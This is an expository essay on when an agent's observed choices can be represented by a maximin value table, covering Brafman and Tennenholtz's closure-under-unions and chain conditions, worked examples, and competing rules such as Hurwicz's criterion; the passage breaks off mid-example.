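# When a maximin model fairly describes an agent's choices, and which choices it cannot describe

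## Maximin, agent models and observed choices: the background

Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty that selects the action whose worst possible result is best. Decision theorists mostly discuss it as advice for people who cannot say how probable the various results are. Someone who has observed an agent's choices, and knows nothing else about the agent, may also use maximin to summarize those choices, treating the agent as if it followed the rule. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Whether the summary is fair depends on the choices, and there is disagreement about how much even a perfect fit shows.

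### Seven choices and a table

*On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) illustrates the descriptive use with a person deciding whether to wear a sweater. The weather will be cold, mild or hot. Sometimes the person knows which, sometimes only that it will be one of two, and sometimes nothing at all. An observer records the person's choice in each of these seven situations. The person wears the sweater after learning that it will be cold and after learning that it will be cold or mild, and leaves it at home in the other five. The question is whether a shorter description can reproduce all seven choices.

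A *state* is one complete way the world outside the agent might be, and here there are three. An *information set* is the set of states the agent considers possible when it chooses. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this a "local state", with the internal condition of a machine in mind. An *action* is something the agent can directly do, which for a robot means sending a control signal to its motors. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's choice, or its ranking of the actions, for every information set. The observer's seven records form a complete policy.

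A *value function* is a table giving each action in each state a place in an order from worse to better. Integers serve as the entries, but only their order counts: replacing 0, 1, 2, 3 with 0, 10, 11, 500 would change no choice. In an information set $I$, a maximin agent with value function $u$ picks the action $a$ for which

$$\min_{s \in I} u(a,s)$$

is highest. A policy is *maximin representable* if some value function reproduces it exactly under this rule. The sweater policy is, and this table does it:

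| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No sweater | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To check it, take the lowest entry in each row over the states still possible, and compare.

| Information set | Worst value with sweater | Worst value without | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 3 | 1 | sweater |
| mild | 2 | 3 | no sweater |
| hot | 0 | 3 | no sweater |
| cold or mild | 2 | 1 | sweater |
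| cold or hot | 0 | 1 | no sweater |
| mild or hot | 0 | 3 | no sweater |
| cold, mild or hot | 0 | 1 | no sweater |

The observer can work out the table from the choices. When the person knows the weather, the choice shows which action is the mistake in that state. The choices between two possible states then rank the mistakes. Since the person wears the sweater when it may be cold or mild, going without it in the cold must be worse than wearing it on a mild day. Since the person leaves it at home when it may be cold or hot, wearing it in the heat must be worse still. With the three mistakes ranked, all the other outcomes can share the top value. This construction uses only five of the seven choices, and the table correctly predicts the other two, which is a small sign that it does more than store the data.

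### Why a short description matters

With $n$ states there are $2^n - 1$ nonempty information sets, and a full list of choices needs an entry for each. A value function needs one entry per action and state. For two actions and twenty states, the list has 1,048,575 entries and the value function has 40. The value function's entries get longer as their number grows. Allowing for that, Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2000), put its size at the order of $nm\log(nm)$ for $n$ states and $m$ actions, while the list grows exponentially.

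Their interest was partly practical. Nobody could write out a million instructions for an artificial agent by hand, and a program that has to reason about other programs needs a manageable model of what those programs will do. They also hoped that experts would find it easier to rank results from best to worst than to supply probabilities.

A short description cannot fit every policy, though. With ten states and two actions, there are $2^{1023}$ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. The corresponding value functions have twenty entries, and only the order of the entries matters, so there are at most $20^{20}$ meaningfully different ones, a number with 27 digits. Nearly every conceivable policy therefore has no maximin table. This helps the model if real agents' policies tend to be among the few that do have one, because a fit is then informative, but the arithmetic alone gives no reason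 to expect that they are.

Brafman and Tennenholtz concede that the saving also has a limit, because a table with a column for every state is still too big for many applications. If thirty yes-or-no features describe the world, there are more than a billion states, and a billion columns are no more usable than a billion instructions. A more compact table would have to build values up from the features, and Brafman and Tennenholtz left open which policies would allow that.

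### "As if" models and Savage's theorem

In the sweater example, the observer has established only that the person chooses as a maximin agent with this table would. The person may not consult a table or think about worst cases. This is an "as if" model, and Brafman and Tennenholtz intend their model that way. They separate two reasons for studying decision rules. Statisticians and engineers usually want to know how to choose, while economists and game theorists often want to know when they may model someone else as choosing in a certain way.

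The tool for that second job is a representation theorem, which lists conditions on an agent's choices and proves that some model of a stated form reproduces any choices that meet them. The pattern comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved the best-known example for expected utility, the average of an action's utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), an act is any function from states to consequences, and the agent ranks all such acts. One of the conditions on the ranking is the sure-thing principle. Roughly, an agent who would prefer one act to another on learning that some event had happened, and also on learning that it had not, should prefer that act without learning either. If the ranking meets this and several further conditions, there exist probabilities for the states and utilities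 for the consequences under which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The conditions don't refer to probabilities or utilities, which the theorem derives from the ranking.

Brafman and Tennenholtz set out to do the same for maximin, and found two conditions on a policy that guarantee a value function. Savage's agent ranks every act, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that would bring sunburn if it snowed and a dry coat if it rained. Brafman and Tennenholtz call most of these acts "fictitious, unintuitive entities". They argue that an observer can physically see an artificial agent do only one thing, which is choose an action, so their conditions concern only real actions. However, the conditions cover the agent's choice in every information set, and no observer of a complicated agent will ever have a record of all those choices.

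There is another price. In Savage's theorem the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are fixed once someone has picked a zero and a unit. The maximin table is much looser. In the sweater example, suppose that going without a sweater in the heat ranks just above wearing one in the heat, and below everything else:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| No sweater | 2 | 4 | 1 |

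Both tables give the same seven choices, but they differ on how a day without a sweater goes in the heat: better than in the cold in the first table, and worse in the second. We could not tell which is true of the person even from a complete record of their choices.

The entries are also hard to interpret as likes and dislikes. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that because a value belongs to an action in a state, it can include the cost of the action and even how likely the state is. A very low entry for the sweater in the heat might reflect a strong dislike of being hot, or a milder dislike combined with a strong suspicion that it will be hot. An observer can reproduce the choices without knowing which is true, but needs to know in order to explain them.

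### Given values and ascribed values

Maximin was a rule for making decisions before it was used to describe an agent's choices. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought it into statistics in 1939. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) describes the underlying idea that a statistical problem is a decision about what to do under uncertainty, so its solution should be an action and not just a statement. In one example from *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950), an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing only some of them, without knowing what proportion is defective. Each possible proportion is a state. Wald calls the loss from each wrong decision in each state "a datum of the problem", meaning that someone specifies it before asking how to choose.

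Wald then looked for the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. This is maximin with losses in place of values, hence the name minimax. Wald thought it reasonable when the inspector has no prior probability distribution over the states. The problem can also be seen as a game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the procedure. Wald admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. This "as if" is also an assumption, but it is about Nature and is part of a piece of advice.

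Milnor (1951) took up the same question with axioms in *Games Against Nature*, a research memorandum that came out in a book in 1954. It starts from a table of payoffs and compares rules for choosing a row by their general properties. One collection of properties singles out maximin, and others single out its rivals. Much of the later argument is about whether those properties are good ones. A common objection is that maximin focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms allow the agent to ignore bad states if payoffs in those states are always lower than in all the others.

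It makes sense to argue like this only because the payoffs come first. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule, has an example with payoffs in dollars over five scenarios:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Option B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Option C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Maximin selects A, although option C pays more in three of the five scenarios and has a worst payoff only a dollar lower. A critic can fairly say that A is too cautious a choice, because a dollar is worth the same under any decision rule.

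Brafman and Tennenholtz take an agent's choices as given and ask which values would make them consistent with maximin. They discuss textbook examples of maximin going wrong, and reply that these examples count against the rule only if their numbers have a meaning independent of it. When the values are ascribed, a number only marks a result's place in the order that makes maximin fit, so a critic cannot use the numbers to show that the agent is too cautious. That seems right, but it also means the numbers cannot show that the agent chooses reasonably. Anyone who wants to say that it does has to argue from the conditions on its choices.

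### Three positions

Brafman and Tennenholtz take the simplest position. Their two conditions refer only to choices, so an observer can in principle check them. If a policy meets both conditions, the observer may use the maximin model, with its short table, without having to claim anything about what goes on inside the agent.

Others can accept the theorem and still think a maximin fit shows little about whether the agent is cautious, because rival models fit the same choices. In the sweater example, the agent could score the sweater +2 for cold, −1 for mild and −3 for hot, add up the scores of the states that are still possible, and wear it if the total is above zero. This is an expected utility calculation with the probabilities folded into the scores, and it produces all seven choices without giving the worst case special attention. Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that every maximin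 representable policy has a table under minmax regret, the rule of choosing the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest.

The remaining position takes the worst case over probability distributions instead of states. Maximin uses no probabilities and takes the lowest value an action has in any state the agent considers possible. Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, computes an option's expected utility under each of a set of priors and takes the lowest result. Its appeal is that it can use a rough idea of the odds. In the sweater example, a person following maximin leaves the sweater at home whenever heat remains possible, even if heat has a one-in-a-thousand chance and cold is nearly certain. If that person has a rough idea of the odds, they can use it only by excluding heat from the possible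 states or by building the odds into the values.

The disagreement is partly about which behaviour each model excludes, since a good fit is only weak evidence for a model that excludes very little. It is also about how many choices an observer would need to see before a model could fail, and whether people in experiments choose as any of these models predict. A model may also pass every such test on past choices and still not help predict the next one.

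## Two conditions on choices that guarantee a compact maximin model

The sweater choices have a maximin table, but most conceivable policies don't. Brafman and Tennenholtz found two conditions that let an observer tell which policies have one without trying every possible table. If the agent has only two actions and is never indifferent between them, it is enough that its choices are closed under unions. With three or more actions, they must also be closed under chains. When the conditions hold, a simple procedure produces the table.

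### Closure under unions

Write $a \succ_I b$ to mean that the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in information set $I$. A policy is *closed under unions* if, for any two actions and any two information sets $U$ and $W$,

$$a \succ_U b \ \text{ and } \ a \succ_W b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \succ_{U \cup W} b,$$

where the union $U \cup W$ contains every state that is in $U$ or in $W$. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of an agent with instructions to bring coffee when it knows that the weather is cold or mild, and also when it knows that the weather is mild or hot. If all it knows is that the weather is cold, mild or hot, closure under unions requires it to bring coffee then too.

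Every maximin agent meets this condition. Suppose $a$ has a higher worst value than $b$ over $U$, and also over $W$. The worst value of $a$ over the union is the lower of its worst values over the two sets. If it comes from $U$, then $b$ has a lower value somewhere in $U$, and adding more states can't raise $b$'s worst value, so $a$ still has the higher worst value over the union. The argument is the same if it comes from $W$.

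When $U$ and $W$ have no state in common, the condition resembles Savage's sure-thing principle and is hard to object to. But in the coffee example the two information sets share the state "mild", so the condition goes further than Savage's.

Brafman and Tennenholtz trace the difference to a property that Milnor discussed, called column duplication. Suppose mild weather has two versions, one with a north wind and one with a south wind, and the wind doesn't affect the result of any action. An agent with this property chooses the same way whether it considers one version possible or both. Given an unlimited supply of such duplicate states, a decision rule is closed under unions exactly when it has this property and is closed under unions of sets that don't overlap. So the agent gives two versions of mild weather no more weight than one. An older suggestion in decision theory is that ignoring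 duplicates suits an agent completely ignorant of the odds.

Larger sets show more clearly how demanding the condition is. In another example, Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. He finds an unmarked bar, and he would eat it if he knew only that it was either Swiss or from one other particular country, whichever country that was. Closure under unions then requires him to eat it when it may be Swiss, German, French, American, Canadian or Israeli. A maximin table can accommodate this, as long as turning down a Swiss bar is the worst entry in it. Plenty of people would take the chance with two countries but not with six, and no maximin table can describe their choices.

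### Building the table for two actions

For an agent that has two actions, is never indifferent between them, and faces a finite number of states, closure under unions is also sufficient for its policy to have a maximin table. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this by constructing the table.

The right action in a state is the one the agent takes when it knows the state, and the other action is the wrong one. When two states $v$ and $s$ have different right actions, $v$ *overrides* $s$ if the agent takes the right action for $v$ when it knows only that the state is $v$ or $s$. With two actions and no indifference, one of two such states always overrides the other. In a maximin table, $v$ overrides $s$ when the wrong action in $v$ has a lower value than the wrong action in $s$.

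Overriding cannot go round in a circle. Suppose state 1 overrides 2, 2 overrides 3, 3 overrides 4, and 4 overrides 1. A state can only override a state with a different right action, so the right actions alternate, say $a$ for states 1 and 3 and $b$ for states 2 and 4. The agent then chooses $a$ in $\{1,2\}$ and in $\{3,4\}$, so by closure under unions it chooses $a$ in $\{1,2,3,4\}$. But it chooses $b$ in $\{2,3\}$ and in $\{4,1\}$, which have the same union, so it must also choose $b$ there, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any circle, because alternating right actions make the number of states even, so we can always split the circle into pairs in these two ways.

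The observer can now fill in the table. For $n$ states:

1. Give the right action in every state the value $n$.
2. Find the states that no remaining state overrides. Give the wrong action in each of them the same value: 0 in the first round, 1 in the second, and so on.
3. Remove those states and return to step 2, until no states are left.

Step 2 always finds at least one state. If every remaining state were overridden by another, we could keep moving from each state to one that overrides it. Since the number of states is finite, we would eventually return to a state we had already visited, completing a circle.

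In the sweater policy, hot overrides cold and cold overrides mild. Mild and hot have the same right action, so neither overrides the other. There are three states, and each right action gets a 3. In the first round, hot is the only state that nothing overrides, so the observer sets

$$u(\text{sweater}, \text{hot}) = 0.$$

With hot out of the way, nothing overrides cold, and then only mild is left:

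$$u(\text{no sweater}, \text{cold}) = 1, \qquad u(\text{sweater}, \text{mild}) = 2.$$

This is the same table that the observer reached by ranking the person's mistakes. The order in which the states drop out (hot, cold, mild) also gives a quick way to use the table. The person takes the right action for the first state on that list that is still possible. They leave the sweater at home if heat is possible, wear it if heat is ruled out but cold is possible, and leave it at home if only mild weather is possible.

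The general proof uses the same list. In any information set $I$, let $w$ be a state that dropped out no later than any other, and suppose $a$ is right for $w$. Then $b$ has a lower value in $w$ than $a$ has in any state in $I$, so maximin picks $a$. To show that the real agent does too, let $v$ be any state in $I$ for which $b$ is right. One of $v$ and $w$ overrides the other, so they can't have dropped out in the same round, and $v$ must have dropped out later. Therefore $v$ doesn't override $w$, so $w$ overrides $v$, and the agent chooses $a$ when it knows only that the state is $v$ or $w$. The agent also chooses $a$ whenever it knows exactly which state it is in and $a$ is right for that state. Together, these pairs and single states make up $I$, so by closure under unions the agent chooses $a$ in $I$.

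The model also covers some agents that don't seem to be thinking about the worst case. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider an agent that sorts states by plausibility and applies maximin only to the most plausible of the states it considers possible. Ordinary maximin also fits this agent if the observer adds a large number to every value in the less plausible states, so that those values are never the minimum while a more plausible state is possible.

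Suppose the person in the sweater example starts to ignore heat unless they are certain of it. We can model this by adding 4 to the two entries for hot weather, which changes them from 0 and 3 to 4 and 7. When it may be cold or hot, the worst value is now 3 with the sweater and 1 without, so the person wears it. When they know it will be hot, they still leave it at home, because 7 is greater than 4. The higher values mean only that the person ignores heat when they are uncertain about it, not that they enjoy hot days more than others, as someone might conclude from reading the table as a list of likes and dislikes.

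### Three or more actions

With more actions, the theorem needs more than a record of first choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the policy completely ranks the actions in every information set, and they interpret the ranking as what the agent would do if its first choice became unavailable. This makes the policy harder to observe, since someone has to take the first choice away to find out what comes second. The value function has to reproduce the whole ranking, meaning that the agent ranks $a$ above $b$ in $I$ exactly when the worst value of $a$ over $I$ is higher than the worst value of $b$.

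Closure under unions still guarantees a table for any two of the actions taken by themselves. The difficulty is getting the tables for different pairs to agree. If someone can ski, walk or jog, the same value for skiing in the rain has to work in comparisons with both walking and jogging.

To deal with this, Brafman and Tennenholtz compare action-state pairs, such as skiing in the rain and walking in the snow. Say that $(a,s)$ is *worse than* $(b,t)$, written $(a,s) < (b,t)$, if three things are true of the agent's rankings:

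$$b \succ_{\{s\}} a, \qquad a \succ_{\{t\}} b, \qquad b \succ_{\{s,t\}} a.$$

For two different states, $(a,s) < (b,t)$ means that $a$ is the mistake in $s$, $b$ is the mistake in $t$, and an agent that doesn't know which of the two states it is in prefers to risk the mistake with $b$. Within a single state, $(a,s) < (b,s)$ means that the agent ranks $b$ above $a$ there. Any maximin table for the agent must give the worse pair the lower value. If $u(a,s)$ were at least as high as $u(b,t)$, then $a$ would have a value of at least $u(b,t)$ in both states, so $b$ could not have the higher worst value.

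The relation is *closed under chains* if, whenever

$$(a_1,s_1) < (a_2,s_2) < \dots < (a_k,s_k)$$

and the two ends are directly comparable, $(a_1,s_1) < (a_k,s_k)$ also holds. The ends are directly comparable if they belong to the same state, or if the agent ranks $a_k$ above $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_1$ above $a_k$ in $s_k$.

In the example that goes with this definition, it may be snowing, raining or warm. The person prefers skiing to walking in the snow and walking to skiing in the rain, and walks if it may be either. So skiing in the rain is worse than walking in the snow. The person also prefers skiing to jogging in warm weather and jogging to skiing in the rain. They really dislike jogging when it's warm, however, and would rather ski than jog if it may be warm or raining. So jogging in warm weather is worse than skiing in the rain. This makes a chain:

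$$(\text{jog}, \text{warm}) < (\text{ski}, \text{rain}) < (\text{walk}, \text{snow}).$$

The person prefers walking to jogging when it's warm and jogging to walking when it snows, so the two ends are directly comparable. Closure under chains then requires that jogging in warm weather is worse than walking in the snow, which means that the person must prefer walking to jogging when it may be warm or snowing. If they do, a table like this one reproduces every preference in the example:

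| | Snow | Rain | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Walk | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Jog | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Closure under unions would not have been enough to guarantee this. Consider a second person, with the following rankings:

| What the person knows | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| snow | ski, jog, walk |
| rain | jog, walk, ski |
| warm | ski, walk, jog |
| snow or rain | jog, walk, ski |
| snow or warm | ski, jog, walk |
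| rain or warm | ski, jog, walk |
| snow, rain or warm | ski, jog, walk |

This person puts skiing first unless rain is possible and warm weather isn't, in which case skiing comes last. They rank jogging above walking unless they know it's warm. For each pair of activities, the rankings are closed under unions. For instance, walking beats skiing only in the information sets {rain} and {snow, rain}, and their union is {snow, rain} again.

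No maximin table fits, however. Jogging in warm weather is again worse than skiing in the rain, and skiing in the rain is again worse than walking in the snow. But this person would rather jog than walk when it may be warm or snowing, which makes walking in the snow worse than jogging in warm weather. The three values would have to form a circle, each lower than the next. Closure under unions rules out such a circle when there are only two actions, because every step then compares the same pair. Here each step compares a different pair, and closure under unions does not restrict how one pair relates to another.

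Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the two conditions together are sufficient when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent has a strict ranking in every information set. If the rankings are closed under unions and the worse-than relation is closed under chains, the policy is maximin representable. The converse also holds. In a maximin table, a worse pair always has a lower value, so the values are ordered along any chain, and the agent's choice between the two ends must follow that order.

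Closure under chains rules out circles, so the observer can again build the table from a list, placing each action-state pair after every pair that is worse than it and numbering the pairs from the start. Take two actions $a$ and $b$ and an information set $I$, and suppose that $(b,w)$ has the lowest number of all the pairs that combine $a$ or $b$ with a state in $I$. Maximin then ranks $a$ above $b$. Now take any state $s$ in $I$ where the agent prefers $b$. If the agent also preferred $b$ in $\{w,s\}$, then $(a,s)$ would be worse than $(b,w)$ and would have a lower number, which is impossible because $(b,w)$ has the lowest. So the agent prefers $a$ in $\{w,s\}$ for every such $s$. As in the case of two actions, closure under unions then implies that the agent prefers $a$ in the whole of $I$.

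The procedure in the 2000 paper differs slightly in letting unrelated pairs share a number. It also contains a small error. When a pair has to rank above several others, a later step can replace the minimum value for that pair with a smaller one, so the resulting table may get a ranking wrong. Keeping the larger of the two minimums fixes this, and the theorem is unaffected.

Brafman and Tennenholtz, who proposed the chain condition, called it "very natural" and a weak form of transitivity in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (1997). By 2000 they still thought it plausible that dislikes should be transitive, but they blamed the condition for maximin's exclusive attention to the worst case, which they called the problematic part of the rule. The worse-than relation compares only the mistakes. Comparing the better action in each state instead leads to a similar theorem for maximax,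 the rule of picking the action whose best possible result is best.

The transitivity itself is hard to fault. The stronger assumption seems to be in the definition of "worse than". One person might choose to walk when it may rain or snow because skiing in the rain is horrible. Another might do so because skiing in the snow is only slightly nicer than walking in it. Under the definition, skiing in the rain is a worse mistake than walking in the snow in both cases, although the second person may not mind it much. People who weigh gains against losses in this way can break the chain condition without being confused.

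### Agents that are sometimes indifferent

The results so far assume that the agent always has a strict preference. Brafman and Tennenholtz extend them to agents that don't, and the conditions become more complicated.

With two actions, the policy may now choose one action or both. Closure under unions now requires the choice in a union to be the choice in one of the two sets, or the two choices combined. For example, if someone wears a sweater in the cold and is indifferent in mild weather, then when it could be cold or mild they can wear the sweater or be indifferent, but they can't prefer to go without it. Chains now need their own condition even with two actions, and they include ties. If someone would wear the sweater in one state, go without it in another, and be indifferent when either state is possible, the two mistakes count as equally bad. The third condition, *respect for domination*,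 applies when information set $W$ overrides $U$, and $V$ overrides $X$, in the sense already defined for states. The choice in the union of all four must then be the same as the choice in $W \cup V$. Together, the three conditions guarantee a maximin table.

Two conditions are again enough for any finite number of actions, even if the rankings contain ties. First, if the agent considers $a$ at least as good as $b$ in each of two information sets, it must also do so in their union, and if it strictly prefers $a$ in both sets, it must strictly prefer $a$ in the union. Second, the chain condition applies to "equally bad" as well as to "worse than".

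Brafman and Tennenholtz add that it is easy to see that every maximin agent meets these last conditions. As written, that isn't quite right. Take two actions and three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Action $b$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The actions are equally disastrous in state 1, so a maximin agent is indifferent whenever state 1 is possible. Under the definition of "equally bad", that indifference makes both $b$ in state 2 and $a$ in state 3 count as equal to the disaster in state 1. Closure under chains then makes them equal to each other, which would require the agent to be indifferent in $\{2,3\}$. But a maximin agent strictly prefers $a$ there, because the worst value of $a$ is 2 and the worst value of $b$ is 1. The conditions guarantee a table, as the theorem states, but an observer who used them as a test could reject a genuine maximin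 agent because of a single tie.

This looks like a fault in the wording, not the idea. *A representation theorem for minmax regret policies* (2007) gives the result for rankings with ties as an exact equivalence, using closure under unions and an acyclicity condition, which rules out certain cycles. It also shows that these two conditions are not enough for minmax regret when ties are allowed, so the claim that any maximin policy also has a minmax regret table can be relied on only for agents with strict rankings.

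### The size of the table and the observations behind it

With this numbering, the table's size is on the order of $nm \log(nm)$ for $n$ states and $m$ actions, because the observer needs at most one number for each of the $nm$ action-state pairs, and each number takes about $\log_2(nm)$ binary digits. For two actions and twenty states, that is at most 40 numbers of 6 digits each, or 240 digits.

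Filling in the table also takes few observations, because the construction uses only the agent's rankings in single states and in pairs of states. With twenty states, the observer needs 20 rankings for single states and 190 for pairs, or 210 out of more than a million. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the algorithm that turns a policy into a table as efficient. The observer can then use the table to predict the rankings in all larger information sets. These predictions are certain to be right if the policy meets both conditions, but an observer who has seen only the 210 rankings doesn't know whether it does.

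The number of states has to be finite. Otherwise each state might have another that overrides it, leaving no first state to start from. Brafman and Tennenholtz were unsure whether the results extend straightforwardly to infinitely many states.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that the agent can be in every possible information set. Most real agents can't. For example, a robot whose thermometer is accurate to within five degrees will never know that the temperature is either 2 or 31 degrees and nothing in between. They say this assumption keeps the presentation simple, and that the results hold "with small modifications" when there are fewer information sets. They don't spell out the modifications, and the obvious one, applying the conditions to whichever information sets occur, fails.

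Suppose there are four states, and the agent is only ever in one of four information sets:

| Information set | Choice |
|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ | $a$ |
| $\{3,4\}$ | $a$ |
| $\{1,3\}$ | $b$ |
| $\{2,4\}$ | $b$ |

The union of any two of these sets never occurs, so the agent cannot violate closure under unions. Still, no maximin table fits, because a table that picks $a$ in the first two sets must also pick $a$ in $\{1,2,3,4\}$, and a table that picks $b$ in the last two must pick $b$ there.

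This is a general problem in testing theories of choice. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) show that researchers who check a theory's conditions only on the observed cases can wrongly conclude that the choices fit the theory. In one example, a person picks $a$ from a menu of $a$ and $b$, $b$ from a menu of $b$ and $c$, and $c$ from a menu of $a$ and $c$. A common condition of rational choice is that if someone picks an item from a menu, they also pick it from any smaller part of that menu that includes it. These choices satisfy the condition only because the person has not been offered all three items at once. Any choice from that menu would violate it. According to de Clippel and Rozen, the right test is whether the observed choices can be extended to a complete set of choices that the theory allows. For maximin, the test is whether every missing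 information set can be given a ranking so that the completed policy meets both conditions.

With two actions and no indifference, an observer can quickly check whether a maximin table fits the agent's choices. Any maximin policy of this kind amounts to a list of instructions like the one for the sweater: if heat is possible, leave it at home; otherwise, if cold is possible, wear it; otherwise, leave it at home. Computer scientists call this a decision list, and Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, gave an efficient algorithm that finds a decision list to fit a set of examples whenever one exists. A version of the algorithm works here. The observer looks for a state such that the agent made the same choice in every observed information set that includes it, puts that state first on the list with that choice, sets aside the observations it accounts for, and repeats with the rest to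 find the next entry. If the list eventually accounts for every observation, it gives a maximin table; if at some point no state qualifies, no table exists. In the example with four information sets, no state qualifies even at the first step, because every state belongs to one set where the agent chose $a$ and one where it chose $b$.

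## Agents whose choices the conditions rule out

An agent can choose sensibly even if no maximin table describes its choices. The two conditions exclude some agents that look confused, but they also exclude people who consider how likely things are and people who judge a mistake by what they could have done instead.

### Adding up advantages

Suppose a commuter can cycle or take the bus. The morning is equally likely to be calm, breezy or stormy. Cycling scores 2 points more than the bus on a calm or breezy morning and 3 points less in a storm. The commuter adds up these differences for the kinds of weather that are still possible and cycles if the total is positive.

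| Information set | Total for cycling | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| calm or stormy | 2 − 3 = −1 | bus |
| breezy or stormy | 2 − 3 = −1 | bus |
| calm, breezy or stormy | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | cycle |

Closure under unions requires the commuter to take the bus when all three kinds of weather are possible. The commuter doesn't, so no maximin table fits these choices. The choices still make sense, because a storm has a one-in-two chance when the commuter has narrowed the weather to a storm and one alternative, but only a one-in-three chance when all three remain possible.

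An agent that adds up points satisfies the condition when the information sets don't overlap, because the sum of two negative totals is negative. Here both sets contain the storm, so its 3 points count against cycling in both totals but only once in the total for the union.

The problem is that the commuter lacks Milnor's column duplication, the property of ignoring exact copies of a state. Brafman and Tennenholtz use such copies to prove their result about overlapping sets, and we can apply their argument to the commuter. If a second storm affects cycling and the bus exactly as the first does, the commuter takes the bus given {calm, storm} and given {breezy, second storm}. These sets don't overlap, so the commuter also takes the bus given all four states, where the total is −2. An agent with column duplication would still take the bus if the second storm were dropped, leaving {calm, breezy,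 storm}. When the commuter drops it, the total rises by 3 to 1, and the choice changes.

Whether an agent should ignore copies depends on what it knows. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, argues that ignoring copies captures complete ignorance better than any other property, because splitting a state into several smaller ones then makes no difference. Someone with no idea of the odds could just as well list two states, stormy and not stormy, instead of three. The Laplace rule, which Gustafsson (2022) discusses in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives each state an equal probability when the agent has no probabilities of its own. A commuter who followed it would take the bus after listing two states and cycle after listing three, which seems arbitrary. But if weather records show that the three kinds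 of morning are equally common, it makes sense to count them.

The same thing happens with Alex, who would eat an unmarked chocolate bar if it could only be from Switzerland or one other country, whichever country that was. If he dislikes all non-Swiss chocolate equally, the other countries are copies of a single state. Suppose eating a Swiss bar is worth 3 points more to him than leaving it, and eating any other bar is worth 2 points less. If he adds up the points for each possible country, eating totals +1 with two countries, −1 with three and −7 with six. He would then eat the bar with two possible countries but not with more, which a maximin agent couldn't do.

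The entries in a maximin table can partly reflect likelihood, but maximin compares only each action's lowest entry, so several small risks can never together outweigh a bigger one. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that most people would find this indifference to likelihood unintuitive. Maximin can still describe some agents that add up advantages, because if each advantage is larger than all the smaller ones combined, adding them up leads to the same choices as maximin.

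### Averaging the best and the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between caution and optimism. Pettigrew (2020), in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, explains that Hurwicz had in mind people whose evidence is too sparse for them to assign probabilities at all. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\alpha \min_{s \in I} u(a,s) + (1-\alpha) \max_{s \in I} u(a,s),$$

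where $\alpha$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ this is maximin, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is maximax.

Brafman and Tennenholtz give an example with four states and equal weights on the best and worst values:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

| Information set | Score of $a_1$ | Score of $a_2$ | Choice |
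|---|---|---|---|
| $\{s_1,s_2\}$ | 2 | 1.5 | $a_1$ |
| $\{s_3,s_4\}$ | 5 | 4.5 | $a_1$ |
| $\{s_1,s_2,s_3,s_4\}$ | 2.5 | 3.5 | $a_2$ |

This choice breaks closure under unions even though the two smaller sets have no state in common. It is harder to defend than the commuter's choice. Suppose the agent has to choose a minute before it finds out whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. It chooses $a_2$, although it can already work out that it will wish it had chosen $a_1$ whatever it finds out. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider closure under unions essential for sets that don't overlap, at least when each action has a definite result in each state and is not a plan during which the agent learns more.

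Hurwicz's rule satisfies column duplication, since copying a state changes neither the best value nor the worst. The problem is that it ignores every value in between. When only $s_1$ and $s_2$ are possible, the best value of $a_1$ is 4, which is why the agent chooses $a_1$. When all four states are possible, the best value of $a_1$ is 5, so the 4 no longer affects the choice.

The rule also needs more information than maximin. Replacing the 3 in the table with 2.1 and the 4 with 2.2 keeps the values in the same order, but the agent would then choose $a_2$ in $\{s_1,s_2\}$. Maskin considers rules that rank the options, ignore labels and copies of states, never pick an option that is worse in every state, and don't jump when values change slightly. He proves that such a rule is maximin if it also depends only on the order of the values and at least once passes over an option with a higher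 best value. So an observer who has only a ranking of results has little room for a compromise like Hurwicz's.

### Dislikes that form a circle

The second person in the skiing example broke closure under chains, because jogging in warm weather was a worse mistake than skiing in the rain, which was worse than walking in the snow, which was worse than jogging in warm weather. A circle of dislikes sounds irrational. However, someone with quite ordinary tastes could have given those rankings:

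| | Snow | Rain | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Walk | 0 | 4 | 1 |
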